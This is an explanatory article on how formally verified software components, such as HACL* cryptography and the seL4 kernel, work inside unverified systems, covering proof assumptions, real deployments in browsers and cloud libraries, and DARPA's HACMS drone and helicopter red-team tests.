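# Verified components inside unverified software and physical systems

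## What does a proof about one component promise, and what does it leave to its surroundings?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a piece of software meets its specification, a precise description of how it should behave. For a sorting routine, the specification might state that the output holds the same items as the input, in increasing order. The code that does the sorting is the implementation. To produce a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification, a person or a program writes out the argument in full detail, and a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, such a proof covers every input the specification admits.

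Engineers rarely verify a whole system. They pick a part, such as an encryption routine or the core of an operating system, prove things about it, and run it inside software that has no proofs. That part is called a verified component, and the verification boundary separates the code that checked proofs cover from the code that people trust without them. Glue code, which includes wrappers, platform-specific stubs and interface code, connects the component to everything else and usually lies just outside the boundary. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews a decade of verified cryptography and reports that bugs kept appearing in glue code while large verified components stayed free of them.

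The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the claimed property to hold, whether or not it has been proved correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to John Rushby in 1981. Papers on verification usually list only the unproved parts, because the proof checker checks the proofs for the rest. Some parts always remain unproved. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), which describes a programming language for drivers and its verified compiler, still assumes that the proof tool is correct, that the processor matches the official Arm specification, and that an unverified linker correctly joins the compiled driver to outside code.

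### What the usual proofs rule out

Calling a component "verified" leaves open which property was proved. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, ranks claims from "no division by 0" up to full functional correctness and control of information flow. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties instead of calling software "formally verified". Four properties come up often.

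Memory safety means that code never reads or writes memory it should not. It rules out buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) and the use of a block after the program has given it back, both of which attackers have long exploited. Memory-safe code can still compute wrong answers. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that the team found while verifying cryptographic code written in Rust, a language whose compiler enforces memory safety in ordinary code. A short function compared two arrays and had to return a byte of all ones if they were equal and zero otherwise. It shifted a number right by 8 bits instead of 16, so some unequal arrays produced a byte other than zero. Every memory access was valid, but the encryption scheme around the function could return a value that depended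 on a secret, even after the scheme's own check had failed.

Code is functionally correct if its specification allows everything the code does. The faulty comparison cannot be proved functionally correct, because its specification requires zero for unequal arrays. A proof of functional correctness often establishes memory safety too. *What the Proof Implies*, a page about the small verified operating-system kernel seL4, lists buffer overflows, null-pointer errors, memory leaks and arithmetic overflows among the faults that the kernel's correctness proof rules out. The proof does not cover properties that the specification leaves out, most commonly running time.

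That omission matters in cryptography, where an attacker who can time a decryption may work out the key. Constant-time code is code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Two programs can return identical outputs even if only one is constant-time, so this property needs separate evidence. Ho and colleagues wrote their code in constant-time style but proved only that it computes the right results. To check for leaks, Microsoft's library relies on fuzzing (running the code on masses of generated inputs) and on symbolic analysis of the compiled program. Bhargavan warns that a sophisticated compiler can turn constant-time source into code that branches on secrets. *Granite* (2026) extends a leakage proof to the design of a processor, but the trusted part still includes an abstract model of the memory hierarchy and another of the outside world.

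Isolation guarantees that one component can affect or observe another only through permitted channels. On a kernel that provides it, a buffer overflow in the audio driver may stop the sound while the critical components keep running. Isolation limits the damage a faulty component can do to others, but it doesn't make that component correct. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system of eight components on seL4 in which the network driver and the log-in component have no proofs. The kernel keeps the log-in component from corrupting the verified gate that enforces access rules, but one route through the system still depends on the log-in component to identify who is logging in.

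### If A holds, then G holds

All of these proofs come with conditions. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on a tool for analysing system designs, gives the standard form, a contract, which is a pair (A, G) of assumptions A and guarantees G. An environment of the contract is any surroundings in which A holds. A component implements the contract if, in every such environment, the component and the environment running together satisfy G. The definition requires nothing of the component in surroundings where A fails.

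In code, the assumption is mostly a precondition, which is what a component's proof assumes about its inputs and caller. Ho and colleagues give the example of a function that replaces a number x with its remainder on division by Q, where Q is 3,329, using two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. The theorem guarantees that if x is smaller than 2Q, the function finishes without crashing and returns the right remainder. It doesn't cover inputs of 2Q or more. For 10,000, the function still returns the right answer (13), but for 15 trillion, the first multiplication overflows 64 bits and the program fails.

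A proof about a component has the form "if A holds, G holds", so it guarantees G in the whole system only if the component's surroundings ensure A.

The rule also applies between verified components, where one component's guarantee can supply the next one's assumption if the two fit. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a small list library. Each function can be proved separately, but a program that calls the functions in an order the designers intended may still be unprovable, because the earlier calls do not guarantee what a later call requires. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes an operation called the quotient, which takes a contract for the whole system and a contract for the existing part and derives what the missing part has to satisfy. The surroundings can therefore have their own specification, at least where someone has written down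 the system's goal in logic.

### A correct search and a wrong answer

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the item. Viper's *Binary Search*, a tutorial for a family of verification tools, builds a version with a machine-checked proof. The function's precondition is that the array is in increasing order. An early version of the contract guarantees, among other things, that if the function reports "not found", no element of the array equals the target.

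Suppose a program uses this function to look for 5 in [5, 1, 3]. The middle element, 1, is smaller than 5, so the search discards it and everything to its left, including the 5. Only the 3 remains, and it is also too small, so the function reports that 5 is absent.

The theorem still holds when a caller passes [5, 1, 3], because it covers only arrays in increasing order. The system that made the call is nevertheless wrong, and rechecking the proof will not find the fault, which is in the caller.

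The tutorial's final contract replaces the clause about absent elements with one about the returned position. It guarantees that the element just before that position is smaller than the target, that the element at it (if there is one) is not smaller, and that "found" is true exactly when the element at it equals the target. When the code searches [5, 1, 3] for 5, it returns the position just past the end of the array, and all of these conditions hold even though the array is unsorted. A caller who concludes that 5 is not in the array is making an inference that is valid only for sorted arrays.

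Who could have made sure that the array was in order? There are four candidates, and they offer rather different strengths of evidence.

A second proof could establish that the array is sorted, if the array came straight from a verified sorting routine. A runtime check could also establish this by scanning the array on entry and rejecting it if two neighbours are out of order. *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) mentions tools that insert such checks where verified code meets unverified code. However, scanning the whole array takes about as long as a linear search, which binary search exists to avoid, and someone has to decide what the system does after a rejection. Testing the calling program on sample data gives evidence that it passes sorted arrays for those samples and perhaps for similar data.

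Finally, a person can be responsible for ensuring that the assumptions hold. The documentation for Go's standard library states that the data must be in increasing order and leaves the programmer to ensure that it is. Verification tools also rely on people more often than one might expect. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for generated monitoring code that leaves users to ensure that their compiler does not change what the program does and that the functions the monitor calls behave as the proof assumes.

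Binary search can also fail on a correctly sorted array. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a version that Jon Bentley proved correct and tested in a well-known programming book. The code found the midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum. On arrays of about a billion elements or more, the sum can exceed the largest number that a 32-bit integer can hold and turn negative. Bentley's proof was about whole numbers of any size, so it did not rule out this overflow. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

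### Where assurance can leak away

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, explain why gaps like Bloch's never close entirely. A proof is a deduction about a formal model, so it supports the empirical claim that a deployed system is secure only as far as the model matches reality. They sort the assumptions into conditions the deployer can control, expectations about what attackers can do, and hypotheses about the domain, such as that hardware performs to its specification. There are nine places to look for such gaps, moving outward from the component's theorem.

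- The specification may be wrong or empty. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proof systems, notes that a misstated theorem passes the checker "while establishing nothing". Reading a theorem properly takes effort even for experts: Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher, needed about a week to understand seL4's main one well enough to teach it.
- The proof tool may accept a false proof. This is probably the smallest worry, since checkers can be tiny (*QED at Large* cites one of under 2,700 lines). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* tells readers to worry about the assumptions on code and hardware first.
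- The compiler may translate correct source into incorrect machine code. Verified compilers exist, and their theorems have conditions as well. CompCert, the best known, preserves a program's behaviour if the program never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, spell out.
- The caller may break a precondition, as with [5, 1, 3].
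- The callee, meaning code or machine instructions that the component itself uses, may not do what the proof assumes. Ho and colleagues take the behaviour of some special processor instructions as axioms, which they transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals.
- The configuration may differ from the one in the theorem. The proof that seL4 prevents information from leaking between partitions assumes that device interrupts are off. Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many users, and with interrupts on the theorem no longer applies.
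- The operator may give a correct component the wrong instructions. A verified access check will admit anyone whom an administrator has put on the list by mistake.
- The hardware may depart from its model. In a row-hammer attack, repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes bits in neighbouring cells, while the proofs assume that a cell changes only when the program writes to it.
- Physics has the last word. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, and a proof about a controller starts from the number that the sensor delivers, whether or not there is ice on the sensor.

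The list of nine questions is long, but it is the main practical benefit of a proof. A reviewer who has it can spend time on those specific questions instead of reading thousands of lines of code. Without a proof, the reviewer would have to check the code as well.

### Why anyone verifies only a part

Mozilla (2017) announced that it was bringing parts of HACL*, a library of verified cryptography, into the security engine of its Firefox browser. The verified code makes up about 40,000 of Firefox's roughly 20 million lines, or one line in 500. An attacker who takes over the unverified part can undo the security of the verified part without finding any error in it. Line counts understate the value of the proofs, though, because mistakes in cryptographic code are both hard to spot and damaging.

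Verification traditionally stopped there because proofs took so much work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs of CompCert at eight times the length of the compiler. Ho and colleagues needed 237,000 lines of proof development for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about fourteen lines per line of code. The work also continues after the proof is complete, because changing one line of code can invalidate a good deal of reasoning.

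AI has quickly changed this calculation. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expected cheap machine-written proofs to transform the economics of the field, and figures supporting this appeared within a year. Ho and colleagues initially took about six months to verify one layer of a post-quantum algorithm. By September 2026, an AI agent took about a week to write and verify a whole additional algorithm, including its specification, plus a few days of human review. They estimate a cost of a few dollars per line of code. At that rate, something the size of Firefox, with 20 million lines, would cost tens of millions of dollars, which a large company could afford.

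Verified cryptography makes the prospects for other software look better than they are, because published standards supply most of the specification before the work starts. Without such a standard, the way to scale up is to prove something that needs very little specifying. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment. "Does not crash" means much the same for every library, which helps explain how one project could cover so many. It is also a much weaker promise than functional correctness, since a library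 that never crashes can still return the wrong data.

Keles doubts that the parts of a program closest to its users can be fully specified. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple, well-defined job, and a user interface to the car's seat, because there is no formula for a good seat. Engineers can prove particular facts about user-facing code, but they cannot prove it correct without an exact definition of correctness.

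## How did verified cryptography get into browsers, operating systems and cloud services?

In 2016 Microsoft Research started Project Everest with INRIA, a French research institute, and Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted to replace the software behind HTTPS, the protocol for secure web pages, with verified parts, including encryption algorithms, certificate handling, and TLS, the protocol that sets up a secure connection. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) acknowledges that only some of this worked. The team did not attempt HTTPS itself and never finished the machine-checked proof of the TLS handshake. Microsoft used the team's handshake code in a networking project for a while, then replaced it with the standard Windows library. The encryption algorithms did far better and now run in Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python.

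Cryptography suits verification unusually well. Published standards supply most of the specification, and the code is small enough for the tools to handle. Bugs in cryptographic code are also common and damaging. Mozilla's *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57* noted in 2017 that popular libraries had been the subject of dozens of security advisories in a single year, for bugs in core algorithms or for misuse of them. The algorithms change slowly, so a proof stays useful for years. Standards also make replacement easier, because any correct implementation of an algorithm can replace another. However, the Everest team found that standards rarely specify how a program calls the algorithm. At one point, the team's own library had four different conventions for error codes.

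### From a published standard to C

That library is HACL*, which Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues presented in *HACL* (2017) with proofs of memory safety and functional correctness and with protections against timing attacks. They start from a public standard, such as the one for Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. They transcribe the standard into F*, a programming language whose types can express logical statements. This transcription is the specification, and a reviewer can compare it with the standard fairly easily.

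The specification runs too slowly for real use, so the developers write a second version in Low*, a subset of F* that corresponds closely to C. They model this version on the fastest C code they know. F*, with help from an automatic solver called Z3, then checks a proof that both versions always give the same result.

*The HACL* approach*, a blog post about the work for Firefox, has a small example. Curve25519 code often has to swap two numbers, x and y, depending on a secret value c. The specification is simple: if c is zero, return (x, y), and otherwise return (y, x). Code that branches like this is not constant-time, so it can leak c. The fast version does the same work in both cases:

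mask = (x XOR y) AND c
return (x XOR mask, y XOR mask)

If every bit of c is 0, the mask is zero and x and y don't change. If every bit of c is 1, the mask is x XOR y. Since x XOR (x XOR y) equals y, applying the mask swaps the two numbers.

The proof requires c to be either all zeros or all ones. In F*, this precondition is part of the type of c, so a verified caller cannot pass anything else. In the generated C, c is an ordinary 32-bit integer without the precondition. A C programmer who passes 1 to mean "yes, swap", with x = 5 and y = 2, gets back 4 and 3. To guard against such mistakes, the Everest team generally turns preconditions into runtime checks in the functions that outside C code will call.

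F* also enforces the constant-time style. HACL* labels each integer as public or secret, and its integer library provides no way to branch on a secret, divide with one, or use one as an array index. This guarantee covers only the source code, since a C compiler can still produce code whose timing depends on secrets.

KaRaMeL, the compiler that turns Low* into C, removes the proofs and produces readable code. The compiler itself has no machine-checked proof. Its designers proved on paper that the translation is correct for a small core language, then wrote the compiler in ordinary OCaml and kept adding features. *The HACL* approach* called it probably the weakest link. By 2025 the Project Everest Team had counted six bugs in KaRaMeL and its support library that no automatic check had caught. One involved adding two 8-bit numbers and halving the sum. With 255 and 1, the result in Low* is 0,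 because the sum wraps around to 0. The translated program returned 128, because C widens the numbers before adding them.

F* is also much bigger than the tiny proof checkers some other projects rely on. The team has found 26 bugs that could make it accept a false proof, three of which were still open in 2025. Most of them occur only in programs that a normal user would rarely write, so they are probably a smaller risk than the translation to C.

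### What Mozilla's engineers asked for

Firefox uses the NSS library for cryptography. *Shipping (some) HACL*, a 2018 post on the integration, lists the requirements for new code. The code had to be correct and no slower than the code it replaced. Reviewers had to be able to read and modify it. It had to run on every platform that NSS supports, or come with a fallback. The two projects had to be able to exchange fixes easily, and the verification tools had to run inside NSS's automated testing.

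The verified code was fast enough to replace the existing code. On 64-bit machines, the HACL* version of Curve25519 performed 19,500 of its main operations per second, compared with 15,100 for the old code. That is 29% more, although Mozilla described it as "almost 20%" faster.

Making the code readable took more work. Mozilla wanted C that its own staff could maintain in an emergency without knowing F*, and the first generated files did not meet that standard. HACL*'s developers changed KaRaMeL to produce more natural code, even printing extra parentheses in arithmetic. Some awkward code remained, such as needless type conversions and temporary variables, and reviewers accepted code that they would have rejected from a human programmer. Mozilla changed only the formatting of the verified C.

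HACL* was a research library that had been tested on few kinds of machine, whereas NSS runs on almost everything, including old systems. Problems appeared on BSD and Solaris. The header file that connects HACL* to special processor instructions, a typical piece of glue code, needed several attempts before it worked on all supported platforms.

Mozilla set up a test job that runs whenever someone changes NSS. It verifies the HACL* code again, regenerates the C and compares it with the files in NSS, so a manual edit to a verified file shows up as a difference. The engineers still ran the standard test cases and reviewed the generated C by eye for translation errors, which the proofs would not have caught.

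### Which parts other projects took

Firefox 57 shipped with the verified Curve25519 in November 2017. Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* (2020) reports that Firefox 60 added verified versions of ChaCha20 and Poly1305, which together encrypt data and detect tampering. By 2025, about 17 algorithms in NSS came from HACL*. It helped a great deal that Mozilla could copy a handful of files for one algorithm instead of adopting a whole library.

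Protzenko, one of the developers, announced EverCrypt in April 2019. It combines HACL*'s C code with verified assembly code behind a single interface. Its best-known success is its version of Curve25519. In 2017, Oliveira and colleagues had published a very fast implementation for newer Intel processors. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested until testing revealed several errors. The Everest team rebuilt the design with proofs, and its version was even faster. Jason Donenfeld, WireGuard's author, put EverCrypt's Curve25519 into his Linux kernel code, and WireGuard became part of the kernel in 2020.

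EverCrypt also has a verified layer that detects the processor's features and picks the fastest implementation they support. As of 2025, no outside user had asked for it. Most already had their own detection code, which is unverified but covers more types of processor. Choosing individual pieces got verified code into products quickly, but adopters left out some of the verified connections between them.

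Python's developers turned to HACL* after a vulnerability in 2022. They began with hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. CPython, the standard version of Python, adopted HACL*'s BLAKE2 hash in August 2024 and its HMAC in April 2025, according to its change log. HMAC uses a hash function and a secret key to show that a message is genuine. Python needed the code to handle failed requests for memory, which HACL*'s proofs had not fully covered, so the team revised the code and the proofs. CPython uses the verified HMAC only when OpenSSL's version is missing or disabled, so many Python programs that compute an HMAC never run the verified code.

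Fiat Cryptography covers a narrower part of cryptography, generating code for field arithmetic along with a proof that the code is correct. Field arithmetic means adding and multiplying very large numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. Algorithms such as Curve25519 spend most of their time on it. Cryspen's *Towards HACS* (2023) lists Fiat under field arithmetic only, with code in C, Rust and Go. By 2019 Google had included Fiat's output in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome.

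| Product | Since | Inside the proof | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (NSS) | 2017 | About 17 algorithms | TLS, certificate checks, processor detection |
| Chrome (BoringSSL) | By 2019 | Field arithmetic for some curves | The steps that build a key exchange or signature from it |
| Linux (WireGuard) | 2020 | Curve25519 | The rest of WireGuard and of the kernel |
| Python | 2023 | Several hash functions, fallback HMAC | The code that connects them to Python, and OpenSSL |

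### Amazon's proofs about existing code

Amazon Web Services maintains a cryptographic library, AWS-LC, which descends from BoringSSL and OpenSSL. Engineers have tested and audited the old code for years, so replacing it with new code is a risk even if the new code has a proof. Amazon and Galois, a company that specialises in verification, therefore decided to prove properties of the code already in use. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by Boston, Breese and colleagues (2021), reported proofs about the AWS-LC code for AES-256-GCM, a cipher, and SHA-384, a hash function. The work took about nine person-months. BoringSSL contained identical code for both at the time, so the proofs applied to it as well.

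Their tool, SAW, runs the compiled program on symbols instead of actual numbers. This produces a formula for each output, and a solver checks that the formula always equals the one from the specification. The method only works if the number of times each loop runs is known in advance, and here that number depends on the length of the input. The proofs therefore covered every possible input at a few fixed sizes. Boston and colleagues picked sizes that exercise every branch in the code and inspected the loops by hand. This makes a bug at some other size unlikely, but the proofs do not rule it out. The proofs also did not cover timing leaks.

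Amazon has since removed some of these limits and documented the others in unusual detail. A 2024 list from AWS has nine verified entries and defines 25 caveats. The SHA-384 proof no longer has a length limit. The AES-GCM proof covers encryption and decryption only in whole blocks of 16 bytes and without "additional data", which the cipher protects from tampering but doesn't encrypt. TLS supplies additional data with every message it encrypts this way, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary secure web connection, even though the connection runs much of the same code. The AES-GCM proof also contains what amounts to an admitted step, meaning one accepted without checking, because SAW doesn't check that the arguments about loops aren't circular.

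The proofs for the elliptic curve P-384 used Fiat's specification of field arithmetic, but the standard build takes that arithmetic from s2n-bignum, an Amazon library with proofs against a different specification. Nobody had proved that the two specifications agree. By May 2026 AWS had dropped P-384 signatures and key exchange from its main list of verified algorithms, along with HKDF, a method for deriving keys. In a later copy of the full list, Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*, those rows are commented out with no reason given. The proofs about P-384 arithmetic in s2n-bignum remain.

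The s2n-bignum proofs are in one respect the strongest described here. AWS (2024) states the theorem for Curve25519 in terms of the exact bytes the processor executes, so no compiler has to be trusted. The proof still relies on the model of the processor, the specification and the proof tool. Since late 2025 the library has also had proofs, for every function that AWS-LC uses, that running time does not depend on secrets. *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a proof for another form of the AES cipher that covers every length from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, a large advance on the 2021 work, which covered only fixed sizes.

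The number of proofs can mislead for newer algorithms such as ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. According to AWS (2026), 191 proofs establish memory safety and type safety for its C code, and 36 proofs for its assembly code also establish correct results and constant-time behaviour. Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale*, adds that the C proofs cover functional correctness "in some cases". Most of the proofs are therefore about the weaker properties. The code is used well beyond Amazon, since AWS-LC is the default cryptography for rustls, a widely used TLS library.

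The rest of AWS-LC has faults like any other large C library. *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* (Rogers, 2026) reported eight, found with the AI tool that Rogers's security company sells. None was in a function that AWS then listed as verified. One fault affected documents with several signers. The code traced only the last signer's certificate back to a trusted authority, so someone could add forged signers ahead of the last one. Another was in HKDF, which had been on the 2024 list, though only with SHA-384. The program crashed if a caller chose a hash function without a fixed output length, because AWS-LC recorded the length as zero and then divided by it.

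Apple and Microsoft have since verified code in their own libraries. Apple has published its implementations of ML-KEM and the companion signature method ML-DSA, with proofs that they follow the federal standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview builds of Windows.

### Nine years of faults in HACL*

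Bhargavan, one of HACL*'s creators, summarised its faults in February 2026. The library has 245,000 lines of F*, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. KaRaMeL adds 1,800 lines of C stubs, about 1.3% of the output, which are small support functions for jobs such as storing a number's bytes in the order the processor expects. Between 2017 and 2026, most of the bugs users found were in the stubs, often on machines where the project did not run its own tests. The team twice found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs.

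Bhargavan does not count the stub bugs, so nobody can work out a failure rate from his account. Even a total of three bugs, all in the stubs, would be striking, because the chance of that would be about two in a million if every line were equally likely to contain a bug.

The proofs are probably the main reason, but not the only one. Stubs deal with differences between machines, which cause trouble in any C library. A mistake in a cipher's arithmetic, by contrast, often spoils every output, so ordinary tests would catch many such mistakes before release. Proofs matter most for errors that show up on very few inputs. The closest thing to a fair comparison is only one case, the fast Curve25519 code from 2017, which did the same job on the same processors without proofs and had several bugs.

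Although there were only two specification errors, they are serious. Both times the proofs were valid but the code was still wrong, so a user would have had a bug in verified code. HACL*'s verified part can be called "bug-free" only if those two errors are excluded.

Bhargavan's position also affects how much weight his account can bear. He now works at Cryspen, a company that maintains verified libraries, and Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reported thirteen vulnerabilities in two of its newer ones. There is little reason to doubt a maintainer who admits to wrong specifications and faulty stubs. His statement that the large verified parts stayed free of bugs is harder to check, because he gives no list of bugs with dates and severities, and people may search less hard in code that they believe has been proved correct. The Project Everest Team supports him in part, reporting that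 much of its code has run in production for years without incident. Yet some of the six KaRaMeL bugs it reports were in the translation itself, a kind of bug he does not mention in his summary of HACL*. It is unclear whether any of those bugs reached a HACL* release.

In October 2025, CPython updated its copy of HACL* to fix another fault, a memory leak in HMAC. A program leaks memory when it fails to release memory it no longer needs. Leaks do not violate memory safety, so a proof of memory safety alone would not have ruled this one out.

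## What did a verified kernel do for a military helicopter and for drones?

A verified cipher returns correct results, but it cannot stop a bug elsewhere in the program from leaking the key. A verified operating-system kernel can do more for the unverified code around it, because every other program runs on top of the kernel and can access only what it allows. The best-documented test of this idea is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers put the verified kernel seL4 into a small drone and a full-sized helicopter, and professional attackers tried to break into both.

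### What the proofs about seL4 guarantee

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor. seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the code that needs that control. Its roughly 10,000 lines of C manage memory, run threads and pass messages. Drivers, file systems and everything else run outside it as ordinary programs.

A program on seL4 needs a capability for anything it uses. A capability combines a reference to an object, such as a thread, a block of memory or a message channel, with a set of rights to that object. The kernel stores the capabilities, so programs cannot forge them. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two components, A and B, that share a message channel. A has the right to send and B to receive. A cannot stop B's thread without a capability for it.

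The kernel's developers first proved that its C code is functionally correct, then that the kernel enforces an access-control policy, a list of what each component may do to the others. Authority confinement guarantees that no component gains more authority than the policy gives it, so an engineer can study the policy instead of every sequence of operations that might pass capabilities around. Integrity guarantees that no component can change data unless the policy allows it. In the example, A can change only its own data, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread.

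The confidentiality theorem guarantees that no component can learn anything about another without permission, except through timing channels. For example, A could still work out what B is doing from how long A's own operations take. The theorem also requires a more restricted configuration than the integrity theorem does.

For ARMv7 processors, the developers extended the proofs to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Both aircraft also relied on the kernel's ability to host virtual machines. As of 2018, though, the Arm version with that feature had an up-to-date proof only of functional correctness.

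### One trusted part on a computer full of untrusted code

The drone was a modified hobby quadcopter with two computers. The flight computer read the sensors and controlled the motors. The mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. A CAN bus, a simple network also common in cars, connected the two. Attackers would normally get in through the mission computer, since it had the radio and the Wi-Fi.

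Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a video of an attack on a quadcopter running conventional software. The attackers exploited an unpatched flaw in the camera software, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the link to the ground, and flew the drone back to their base.

In the seL4 version, the designers split the mission computer's software into components. One handles the radio link. A crypto component holds the keys, decrypts each message from the ground and checks that it is authentic. It passes genuine commands to the CAN driver, which forwards them to the flight computer. The camera software and the Wi-Fi run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. The virtual machine's only connection is a message channel to the crypto component, through which it sends image data to the ground.

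An attacker who takes over Linux cannot read or overwrite the keys, because they are in the crypto component's memory, for which Linux has no capability. The attacker also cannot send commands to the flight computer, because Linux has no channel to the CAN driver. But the attacker can send any message to the crypto component, so that component has to handle bad input safely.

Klein and colleagues conclude that the mission computer's security depends only on the kernel's isolation, the configuration and the crypto component. All of Linux is outside the trusted computing base for flight commands. Their conclusion slightly understates what must be trusted, because a bug in the CAN driver could still garble a genuine command after the crypto component has checked it, but an attacker cannot reach that driver directly.

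The evidence for the crypto component is much weaker than for the kernel. The team wrote it in Ivory, a language the company Galois created for the programme, which compiles to memory-safe C. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, and its arrays have fixed lengths. This rules out buffer overflows, but it doesn't show that the component authenticates messages correctly. The team also assumed that the encryption is strong and didn't try to prevent radio jamming.

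### Breaking into the original aircraft

The attackers, known as the red team, came from Draper Laboratory, the security company AIS and Oxford University. They had six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code. By February 2013 they had taken control of every original vehicle in the programme, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

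*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the drone themselves. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which is 32 feet long and can fly with or without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the red team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

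The researchers then worked in three 18-month phases, and the red team retested the vehicles after each one. The aircraft part of the programme cost $18 million. In the first phase, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, that it dropped malformed or unauthenticated messages, and that any genuine message that reached the drone would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team could not break in by radio. The drone did not yet run seL4, so this first success came from safer code and proper authentication.

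The second phase added the mission computer with seL4 and Linux. This time the red team also received root access (full administrator rights) to Linux, so they could run any code there. In one test they attacked from inside the drone in flight. They destroyed the camera application but could not get out of the virtual machine running Linux or disturb the flight.

### Four steps to retrofit a helicopter

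Rewriting nearly everything was feasible for a hobby drone, but the helicopter's mission computer ran a single application of 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and its flight computer ran another 20,000 lines of C. Boeing's engineers did most of the re-engineering. Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of the work on the mission computer in four steps and compare it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

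The engineers began by moving the whole application, with its copy of Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This made the other steps possible, but it made the system no safer, since an attacker who broke into the application still controlled everything in it.

The engineers then split the application. One virtual machine handled communication with the ground station, another handled navigation by camera, and a separate component gave both access to the network. The engineers had to limit what these parts could send each other, because isolation gives little protection if one part can still interfere freely with another through messages.

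The team then replaced the most important virtual machine with small programs, written in Ivory, that run directly on seL4 without Linux. These programs took over communication, encryption and the mission manager, which directs the flight plan. The camera and the Wi-Fi stayed in a Linux virtual machine, because rewriting them would have taken more effort than it was worth.

Finally, Klein and colleagues worked out what this evidence established about the whole aircraft. They expected the Linux machine to have vulnerabilities. The worst an attacker who took it over could do to the rest of the system was send false data to the mission manager, which checks the data it receives from the camera.

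That remaining channel gives the camera a legitimate way to influence where the helicopter flies. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its position, and that the helicopter then circles over it. Isolation blocks any other way for the camera to influence the flight path, but only the mission manager's checks can catch a false position sent through the permitted channel. As a further safeguard, the team added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

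### From a diagram to a running system

Engineers reason about such a design as a diagram of boxes and arrows. The kernel represents it as tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open a path that the diagram doesn't show. Much of the HACMS work went into making the objects and capabilities match the diagram.

The diagram was a model in AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software of a system. A tool called AGREE checks such models using contracts, the pairs of assumptions and guarantees described earlier. *CASE overview* (Cofer, 2022), a presentation on a later DARPA programme, gives a small example. The whole system accepts numbers below 10 and must return a number below 50. Components A and B each accept inputs below 20. A guarantees an output less than twice its input, and B guarantees an output less than its input plus 15. Component C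 adds its two inputs.

Suppose A passes its output to B, C adds the outputs of A and B, and all the values are whole numbers. The largest input is 9, so A returns at most 17, which satisfies B's assumption. B then returns at most 31, and C returns at most 48. The system meets its guarantee as long as each component meets its own. AGREE does not analyze the components' code, so engineers have to establish in some other way, sometimes only by testing, that A returns less than twice its input.

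On the helicopter, the team used AGREE to check the rules for what each ground station may control. For instance, a station with permission to operate the camera should not be able to set a new route.

A second tool, Resolute, builds assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Cofer and colleagues give the example of a claim that the aircraft carries out only unmodified commands from the ground station. The claim depends on the encryption algorithm being correct and on every command passing through the decryption component. Resolute checks the second condition by following the connections in the model, and it updates the argument when the model changes.

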